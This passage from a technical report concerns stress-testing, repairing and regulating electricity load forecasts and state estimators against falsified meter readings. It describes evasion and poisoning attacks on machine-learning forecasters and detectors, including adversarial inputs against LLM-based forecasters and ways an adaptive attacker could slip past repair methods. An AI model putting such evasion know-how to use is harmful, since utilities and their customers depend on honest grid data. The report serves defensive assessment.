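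*Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a similar time limit, which ranges from 3 to 150 readings depending on the dataset. With hourly meter readings, 150 would be more than six days. The limit should be based on when the decision at risk has to be made. For example, if the day-ahead market closes at 11:00, an alarm at noon is too late to correct that day's bids.

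Slow attacks need a separate test. Hoque and colleagues compared two detectors by gradually increasing a false voltage angle. One detector was forecast-based, and the other measured how far the estimated state was from the grid's usual states. The table shows how often each detected the attack before the trial ended.

| Increase per estimate | Forecast, 14-bus | Usual states, 14-bus | Forecast, 118-bus | Usual states, 118-bus |
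|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The detector based on usual states did much better, but the trials were short. At the slowest rate, the false angle on the 14-bus grid had reached only about 0.46° when the trial ended, so some of the missed attacks may not yet have done harm. A longer trial could show whether the detector catches such attacks before they do harm.

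For slow attacks, an assessor should ask how long the attack had run before the first alarm and how large the prediction error was by then. The operator can compare that error directly with the largest one it can tolerate when making decisions.

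## Keeping predictions usable after an alarm

After an alarm, the operator still needs the next forecast. They can leave out the suspect readings or replace them with estimates. They can also switch to a simpler forecast, or make decisions without one.

### Dropping or rebuilding the readings

The invented feeder has 109 meters, each reading 10 kW. Suppose an attacker raises 32 of these readings by 20% and the detector flags exactly those 32. The forecaster adds up all the readings, so its forecast depends on what the operator does with the flagged ones.

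| Treatment of the 32 readings | Forecast (kW) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1,154 | +5.9% |
| Set them to zero | 770 | −29.4% |
| Drop them and scale up the other 77 | 1,090 | 0% |
| Use last week's readings of 9 kW each | 1,058 | −2.9% |

Setting the readings to zero after an alarm does five times as much damage as the attack. An attacker who knew that the utility did this could set off the detector on purpose.

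Scaling up works here only because the customers are all alike. If the 32 houses had heat pumps and actually used 15 kW each on a cold evening, the true load would be 1,250 kW and the scaled-up forecast would be 12.8% too low. Dropping readings is safest when only a few are suspect and others measure much the same thing. In a state estimate, dropping readings can leave too few to determine the angles, or remove the correct reading, as in the three-bus example.

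Many learned forecasters need the same set of inputs every time, so they can't skip one. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) points out that training a separate model for every combination of missing inputs soon becomes impractical. With 109 meters, there would be $2^{109}$ combinations. An alternative is to train one model to keep its worst-case error small when inputs are missing.

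Reconstruction keeps the inputs complete. One simple rule fills each gap with the median of the same meter's readings at that hour and weekday over the previous eight weeks. In *Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data*, Liang (2026) used this rule for gaps of up to 48 hours in the histories of 12 buildings, then trained forecasters on the repaired data. The faults were simulated sensor errors, such as readings 100 times too large, not attacks.

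Liang's first version, which filled gaps only by repeating the last valid reading, made forecasts 25% worse than leaving the faults in. Of the 22,033 readings it quarantined, only 19 were simulated faults. One meter reported in such coarse steps that its readings often stayed the same for hours, and it lost 98% of its training year. Liang then added the median rule and set the limits separately for each building. After these changes, forecasts from the repaired data were about as good as those from the original data.

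### Switching to a simpler forecast

The simplest fallback in Liang's study uses the load from the same hour a week earlier as its prediction. The table compares its error with that of three learned models on a common scale.

| Forecast | Original training data | 0.1% of training data faulty | 1.6% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.760 | 1.415 | 4.545 |
| Random forest | 0.741 | 1.040 | 3.393 |
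| Ridge regression | 0.812 | 1.192 | 2.843 |
| Same hour last week | 1.040 | 1.040 | 1.040 |

The last row stays the same because the rule has no training step to poison. But the rule uses last week's readings, so it fails against an attacker who has been falsifying them for more than a week. If the attack is on the AMI, a fallback based on feeder readings collected through SCADA, or on the calendar and weather, would be safer.

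On the original data, the simple rule's error is 37% higher than gradient boosting's. In the earlier tolerance example, the operator allowed 30 MW for ordinary forecast error and had 20 MW to spare, but an attacker could lower the forecast by 35 MW. Using the simple rule as the fallback raises the allowance to 41 MW and reduces the spare margin to 9 MW. The plan is still safer than before if the attacker can't alter anything the fallback uses.

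Some operators already keep alternative forecasts ready. Khan's *Probabilistic Near Term Uncertainty Risk Assessments* says that ERCOT has several load forecasts tied to different weather models and picks one based on its past performance and the weather conditions. ERCOT staff can also override a wind forecast by hand or select a different one, according to Mago's *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*. Switching helps little if all the forecasts rely on the same falsified load history.

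The utility should decide in advance when to switch to a fallback method. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their partners advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

### Handing the decision to an operator

An operator may know about events missing from the model's data, such as a factory closing for the day, and can phone a power station to check its output. Human review works best when there is time to investigate and evidence from outside the suspect system.

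ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2024) includes a procedure for responding to load forecast errors. In ERCOT's 2023 instructions for shift supervisors, one step in monitoring spare capacity applies only if the load forecast "is reasonable". This condition is sensible, but a careful attacker will try to make the false forecast look reasonable.

*Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) advises control rooms to decide beforehand when to stop relying on the state estimator. It suggests a time limit, such as 10 or 15 minutes, for starting an alternative assessment. Staff could use offline tools or get help from a neighbouring control centre. However, control centres exchange data, so the neighbour may have received the same false readings.

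North American control rooms have some experience of working without state estimation or contingency analysis. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 103 losses of state estimation or the contingency analysis that depends on it. Across all the control-room failures in the report, the median outage lasted about an hour and no customers lost power. These figures suggest that operators can manage short outages, but a falsified estimator keeps running, so operators may not realise they need a substitute.

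Companies in a study by FERC and NERC (2017) said that restoring power after a blackout would take longer without SCADA or other control-room software, especially for steps that need a lot of coordination. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to work manually. A utility that plans to hand decisions to its operators therefore needs to let them practise working manually.

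### The Vanderbilt repair method

The Vanderbilt group later built a repair method for the load forecaster it had attacked. Zhou, Canady and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Power Grid Load Predictions*, combined reconstruction with feedback from recent forecast errors:

1. The software randomly leaves out some readings, such as 5% of them, and an autoencoder estimates the full set from the rest.
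2. If a meter's reading is too far from the estimate, the software replaces it with a reconstructed value.
3. The software repeats this for 20 to 80 cycles.
4. It makes forecasts from repairs at three levels of sensitivity and combines them. When the forecast error is large and growing, it gives more weight to whichever level came closest to the previous hour's actual load.

The random dropout matters because the attacker in the 2019 study had evaded the detector by keeping only changes it would accept. With dropout, a change that passes in one cycle may fail in the next. If each cycle had a 5% chance of catching an altered meter, 80 independent cycles would miss it only 2% of the time. But if each cycle also had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest meter, 80 cycles would flag 55% of the honest meters. (These percentages are invented.)

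With 5% dropout and 80 cycles, the method produced these mean squared errors:

| Meters altered | No repair | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.173 | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| 20% | 0.311 | 0.143 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 0.538 | 0.232 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 0.921 | 0.523 | 0.301 |
| 50% | 1.329 | 0.862 | 0.500 |

The error on unaltered data was 0.126. Even in the best result for 40% in this table, 0.301, the typical error was therefore about 1.5 times its normal size. The units are as doubtful as in the 2019 study, but the ratios still hold.

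Reweighting can also make predictions worse. With 40% of meters altered, 20% dropout and 20 cycles, it raised the error from 0.541 to 0.912, almost as high as with no repair. With 40 cycles, the error was 0.994, which is worse than no repair. But at 20% dropout and 20 cycles, reweighting helped when 30% or 50% of meters were altered. A utility wouldn't know in advance what share of its meters had been altered, so it couldn't tell whether reweighting would help.

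Zhou and colleagues suggest that high dropout makes the repair unstable, and recommend low dropout with many cycles. The weights may also contribute to the instability. Each update subtracts 0.05 from all three weights and adds 0.15 to the best one, with no lower limit, so a single update can change weights of 1, 0 and 0 to 0.95, 0.10 and −0.05. A utility that tries this method should at least prevent negative weights.

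Reweighting also needs a trusted reading of the previous hour's true load. Suppose the invented feeder's utility instead uses the sum of its customers' meters, which the attacker has raised from 1,090 to 1,154 kW. A repair that correctly forecast 1,090 kW would appear 64 kW too low, so the software would shift weight away from it. A feeder reading sent through SCADA would avoid this if it arrived within the hour. But a utility with that reading could also forecast from it directly, and the study doesn't compare the two approaches.

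The study also doesn't describe an attack designed to survive random dropout. An adaptive attacker could attempt one by testing each change to the data against many dropout patterns.

### Repair at local centres, auditing above them

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues proposed a defence for a three-layer energy system. Meters and other end devices form the bottom layer. In the middle layer, local control centres collect the devices' readings, check and repair them, and make the forecasts. The top layer consists of virtual power plants, which combine many small generators, batteries and customers and trade in the electricity market. In this layer, a language model searches equipment logs for attacks, and a person reviews what it finds.

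A learned detector at the local centre selects which inputs to repair. In one comparison, it wrongly rejected 2.2% of genuine samples. Since real attacks are rare, most repaired inputs would probably be genuine, so the repair must not distort them much.

The repair uses a wavelet transform, which splits a series of readings into a slow trend and faster fluctuations. The simplest version works on pairs of readings. If two true readings of 10 become 12 and 8, their average is still 10, so removing the difference between them restores both. If both become 12, there is no difference to remove, so both readings stay wrong.

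Shi and colleagues apply a more elaborate version to 256 hourly readings at a time. The software finds the most similar period in the customer's unaltered history and reduces the fluctuations by whatever amount brings the repaired series closest to that period. It doesn't substitute the old period for the new readings, because that could hide a real change in demand. If the most similar period is too different, the software skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that load will stay at a recent level.

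| History and conditions | Input error removed | Repairs that made the forecast worse | Rejected inputs that the software repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same customer, same season | 61.8% | 2.1% | 94.2% |
| Different customer | 45.6% | 6.8% | 78.4% |
| Same customer, different season | 42.8% | 8.4% | 72.6% |
| Same customer, rare event | 29.4% | 9.7% | 55.1% |

Skipping doubtful repairs is a good trade. Without that rule, the software removed slightly more input error in ordinary conditions, 63.4%, but made 5.4% of forecasts worse instead of 2.1%. (A forecast counts as worse if its error rises by more than 1%.)

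The figures for input error use squared differences, so a 61.8% cut means readings are typically about 38% closer to the truth. For rare events, the improvement is only about 16%. The benefit also varied by forecaster. Repair removed 39% to 89% of the squared error that the attack had added to TimeLLM's forecasts, but only 9% to 45% of the squared error it had added to TimesFM's.

During rare events, the software used the persistence forecast for almost half the rejected inputs. The 9.7% covers only repairs, so it excludes these cases. Persistence is a poor forecast when load is climbing towards a peak, and it repeats the falsification if it starts from the rejected readings. An operator should at least start it from the last trusted value.

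Shi and colleagues tested the language model separately, on simulated logs covering 30 days of grid operation. It found 14 of 18 attacks and raised five false alarms, while simple rules found 11 attacks and raised eight false alarms. The language model found all seven attacks that used malicious commands, but only two of the four that manipulated measurements to mislead the control centre.

The researchers had given it a list of the four possible attack types, with examples from another simulated grid, so the test doesn't show whether it could recognise a new type. It also did worse with incomplete logs, finding about 67% of the attacks when a quarter of the log was cut off. This matters because intruders may erase logs, as they did in Poland.

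Every alarm must cite a time, device and log entry that match the original log. This stops the model from inventing evidence, but it can still make a wrong diagnosis from a real log entry, so the person reviewing the alarm also has to check the reasoning. Only people can authorise a response. This is consistent with the view of CISA and ASD's ACSC that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

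### What the two attacks leave untested

Shi and colleagues tested the repair against only two kinds of false data. The first, from *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, moves each reading up or down by the same small amount, choosing the direction by querying the forecaster. That paper also suggested filtering inputs as a defence. The second comes from *GenIAS* (Darban, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to produce unusual data for training detectors, not to mislead a forecaster. It exaggerates the variation in a series while keeping its central pattern.

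Neither method is designed to raise every reading steadily or let a false trend build up over weeks. Wavelet repair would probably do little against such changes because they look like part of the slow trend. Shi and colleagues mention gradual shifts in their threat model, so this gap is important.

Replayed readings could also be difficult to repair. If an attacker sends a customer's genuine readings from a mild week during a cold one, the readings may closely match the history used for the repair. The tests also treat each customer's series separately, so they don't cover load redistribution. The threat model allows the attacker to know how the defence works, but neither attack was designed to evade it. The results are good evidence of recovery from irregular changes, but they provide little evidence about a patient or adaptive attacker.

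### Recovering in the right order

The first step is to isolate the suspect devices so that the attacker can't reach others. In a test network, Lekidis and colleagues automated this by moving devices into a separate network segment and starting a standby head-end if the main one was suspect. Apart from reinstalling firmware, the steps took 5 to 10 seconds. The standby shouldn't share passwords with the main head-end or copy readings from its database without checking them.

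Isolating a concentrator also removes its customers' readings, so the utility must have the fallback forecast ready to use immediately. The utility may also need the fallback for the following day, because day-ahead forecasts can use the previous day's meter readings.

The utility should then preserve evidence before cleaning anything. Lekidis and colleagues' automated procedure reinstalls a suspect meter's firmware soon after isolating it, which could destroy the malicious version. The utility should copy the firmware first, at least from a sample of meters, and save the logs and original readings where the intruder can't edit them.

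Shi and colleagues' records would help here. Each input gets an identifier that links it to the detector's decision, the forecasts before and after repair, and the resulting market bid. The record also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the received readings. Investigators can use the hash to check whether anyone later changed the stored readings, but not to recover the originals.

The devices need new keys and passwords as well as clean firmware before the utility can trust them again, because an attacker who still has the old ones can return. Lekidis and colleagues test cleaned devices on the isolated network before reconnecting them. After that, the utility can compare the devices' readings with those of an independent feeder meter for a while before the main forecast uses them again. An end to the alarms isn't enough evidence that the devices are safe, because the attacker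 may only have paused.

The last step is to check every model trained since the earliest sign of the intrusion, which may be months before the alarm. This includes detectors and repair models, since an autoencoder trained on false readings may accept similar ones later. A quick first check is whether each forecaster still predicts trusted loads more accurately than the same-hour-last-week rule. In Liang's tests, all the models trained on faulty data failed this check, but with 0.1% of the data faulty, the random forest failed only narrowly, with an error equal to the rule's. A slightly less damaged model would have passed, so the comparison with an older model is still needed.

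## What rules require and what evidence an assessor should ask for

None of the main grid-security rules in force in North America or the EU in December 2026 requires a utility to test its load forecasts or state estimates against falsified readings. Some do require part of the groundwork, such as an equipment inventory or a tested continuity plan.

### North America: the NERC CIP standards

NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, makes them binding in the United States. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards set cybersecurity requirements for companies that own or operate the bulk electric system, roughly the high-voltage grid and the power stations connected to it. US law excludes local distribution from NERC's authority, so the standards generally don't cover smart meters or data concentrators.

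NERC's standards focus on computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, so they normally cover a state estimator in a transmission control centre but usually not a day-ahead load forecast. If a utility buys its forecasts, the standards bind the utility, not the supplier. FERC has ordered NERC to address supply-chain risks in new or revised standards, which may eventually affect more purchased software.

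CIP-012 deals directly with data integrity, requiring control centres to protect the real-time monitoring data they send one another against unauthorised changes. It doesn't cover the link between a substation and a control centre, and it doesn't help if a reading was already false when sent. No CIP standard requires tests with falsified measurements. A separate NERC operating standard requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, so they need a fallback method when the estimator fails.

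FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved eleven revised CIP standards, mainly to accommodate virtual machines. They take effect in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but the 24-month rule it describes implies 1 July.

In a separate rule issued at the same time, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which covers systems in the lowest impact category. Utilities will have to authenticate remote users and protect their login details. FERC is concerned that someone could attack many of these systems together. The attackers in Poland did much the same to wind and solar farms with weak remote-access logins.

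### The EU network code

The EU's network code on electricity cybersecurity, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366* (2024), covers grid operators, power producers, electricity markets and critical IT suppliers, including some outside the EU. Its main duties apply only to companies that national authorities have identified as high-impact or critical-impact, and the authorities have until 13 June 2028 to notify them. Until then, companies can apply the code voluntarily, according to *Network Code on Cybersecurity* by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

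Whether a company counts as high-impact depends mostly on its size. ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity's *Provisional Electricity Cybersecurity Impact Index (ECII)* recommends a threshold of 1,500 MW in Germany and 250 MW in Portugal. A distributor with a peak load of 1,000 MW would be high-impact in Portugal but not in Germany. Authorities can also add smaller companies if one attack could hit them all and their combined size exceeds the threshold. This could include small wind farms like the ones in Poland.

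*Provisional List of Union-wide High-Impact and Critical-Impact Processes*, by the same two bodies, gives a good idea of which systems the code will cover:

- **Predictors:** The list includes the load and weather forecasting systems that distribution control rooms use, and transmission operators' state-estimation tools.
- **Meters:** It includes smart meters and head-ends, but under the heading of disconnecting customers remotely. A company could protect the disconnection commands well and still neglect the readings. The list doesn't name concentrators, though it does include communication networks that link control centres to field devices.
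- **Outside services:** Companies that supply software as a service for high-impact applications can be in scope, so a bought-in forecast may be too.
- **Long-term forecasts:** These are out, because operators can make up for a bad one by monitoring the grid closer to real time. That is less reassuring if the attacker can falsify the real-time readings as well.

Companies should assume that an attacker has fully compromised a process's data when they work out how much power the process affects. This assumption is close to the worst case in a stress test, but companies use it only to decide which systems the code covers.

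Once bound by the code, a company must keep an inventory of the relevant assets and assess its risks every three years, including the risk to data integrity. The code's detailed rules on protecting information cover what companies exchange under the code, such as attack reports, but not meter readings. ENTSO-E and EU DSO Entity's *Provisional list of standards* (2025) draws the expected security controls from ISO/IEC 27001, a general information-security standard.

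The code has stronger requirements for fallback. Companies must test their response to a cyberattack every year and their continuity plans at least every three years. If a continuity test finds a weakness, they must fix it and test again within 180 days or explain the delay to the authority. Critical-impact companies must also have an independent audit or take part in a national verification scheme. The code requires auditors to understand electricity cybersecurity, but not machine learning or state estimation, so some may be unable to judge a stress test.

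### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that directly addresses poisoning and evasion attacks. It classes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems must take appropriate measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. They must also design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it.

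These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the category that includes electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to explain how suppliers can comply. Utilities that use AI still have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of it.

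Even after 2027, the high-risk duties will probably not cover an ordinary load forecaster. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A learned system that detects dangerous overloads would fit this description better than a day-ahead market forecast. The preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which probably rules out most false-data detectors. Meters and concentrators aren't AI systems, and a conventional state estimator probably isn't one either.

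If a utility bought a forecasting system that counted as high-risk, the supplier would have most of the duties. The utility would have to use the system as instructed and assign someone to oversee it. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

### Official guidance

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC on AI in operational technology (computers that monitor or control physical equipment) comes closest to what a defender of grid predictions needs. It advises operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and to have people try to attack the AI system. It also advises them to compare the number of false alarms and real ones, and to plan how to bypass the AI if it fails. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how large a falsification to test or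 what result is good enough.

It advises operators to keep updating their models with new operational data, but this could train the models on falsified readings unless the utility quarantines those readings first.

The US standards agency NIST also has voluntary guidance on adversarial machine learning, revised in 2025. The guidance defines evasion and poisoning attacks and describes the known defences and their limits. It is useful for agreeing on terminology with a supplier, but it isn't specific to electricity and doesn't set a pass mark.

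### Should more of this be compulsory?

A utility may spend less on security than would be best for everyone because it doesn't bear all the harm when it makes a bad decision from false data. Its customers and neighbouring grids can lose power too. The attackers in Poland used weaknesses, such as default credentials, that many sites hadn't fixed even though the fixes were cheap.

Some evidence suggests that rules help. Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment* summarises a 2026 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found that critical sectors have steadily improved as organisations respond to new rules and threats. Electricity is among the most mature sectors. But the report doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the threats.

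The main objection is cost. PolicyRisk, which summarises US regulations, reports FERC's estimate that complying with CIP-003-11 will cost 1,673 organisations a total of about $25 million over three years. That averages about $5,000 a year each, which is little for a large utility but could matter to a very small one. The EU code lets authorities exempt a company from its security controls for up to three years at a time if the costs would significantly exceed the benefits.

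Critics also argue that compliance paperwork takes staff away from security work, and there are signs that the burden is real. FERC approved CIP-003-11 at the same time as CIP-003-10, the version it will replace. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would simplify NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. The EU code gives companies four hours to report a serious attack, but the French energy regulator, CRE, said in its *Délibération N°2026-125* (2026) that it didn't have the capacity to process such reports in time. None of this measures how much security work the paperwork displaces, so the objection is plausible but unproven.

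It makes sense to require basic protections such as proper authentication, which are cheap and well understood. Requiring a particular false-data detector would be premature, because even the strongest one in the 300-bus comparison often missed the new attack. For predictors that affect important decisions, regulators could instead ask for a short file of test results. A utility would have to run the tests to produce it, so more of the compliance effort would go into security.

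### The evidence file

An assessor can ask for this file now, whether or not a rule requires it.

| Item | What it should contain | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Reach map | The readings an attacker could alter from each device, treating devices with a shared password as one | The EU code requires an asset inventory, but not a list of readings |
| Trusted measurements | Which readings the utility trusts, how it protects them and what route they take | No rule requires this list; CIP-012 protects data sent between control centres |
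| Stress-test results | The largest error an attacker could cause from each device or group of devices | The AI Act will require protection against such attacks, but only for high-risk systems |
| Detector results | The miss rate for each attack, including one designed to evade the detector, and the false alarms per year | None; official guidance recommends attack testing and attention to false alarms |
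| Error tolerance | The smallest prediction error that could cause a harmful decision | None; official guidance recommends performance and safety thresholds |
| Rehearsed fallback | The date of the last drill, how long the switch took and how accurate the fallback was | The EU code requires continuity tests, but not of forecasts specifically |

The items are most useful together. Suppose the utility with the invented 109-meter feeder finds that an attacker with two concentrators could raise 37 readings by 20%, which would shift the forecast by 74 kW. The utility can tolerate an error of 30 kW, so judged by the stress test alone, the forecast looks unsafe. But the utility also compares the customers' total with a trusted feeder reading, and an attacker who knows about this check can hide a shift of only about 11 kW. A larger shift would set off an alarm, so the forecast stays within tolerance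 if the utility responds in time. In the last drill, staff took 20 minutes to switch to a forecast based on feeder readings, which is fast enough for an hourly forecast.

This conclusion depends on the feeder reading. If a technician later reconnects the feeder meter through one of the two concentrators, the attacker can falsify both sides of the comparison, and the full 74 kW could go unnoticed. The utility should therefore update the file whenever it changes a communication route, retrains a model or switches supplier. The EU code's three-year cycle is too slow, because a model retrained monthly would change 36 times between assessments.

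The assessor should choose some of the test dates and attacks, since the utility could otherwise pick only easy ones. A utility that buys its forecasts needs the supplier's cooperation, which is easiest to get before signing the contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to make suppliers explain their AI features and report any sign that the system could give bad advice. The EU code's purchasing recommendations will include a right to audit the supplier's security. If the supplier won't share its own test results, the utility can still run a query-only stress test.

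The finished evidence file would show an attacker which devices to break into and how large a falsification would go unnoticed. The EU code keeps the asset inventory out of the risk report that companies send to the authority, but inspectors can check the listed assets. An assessor could likewise read the evidence file at the utility and take away only the conclusions.
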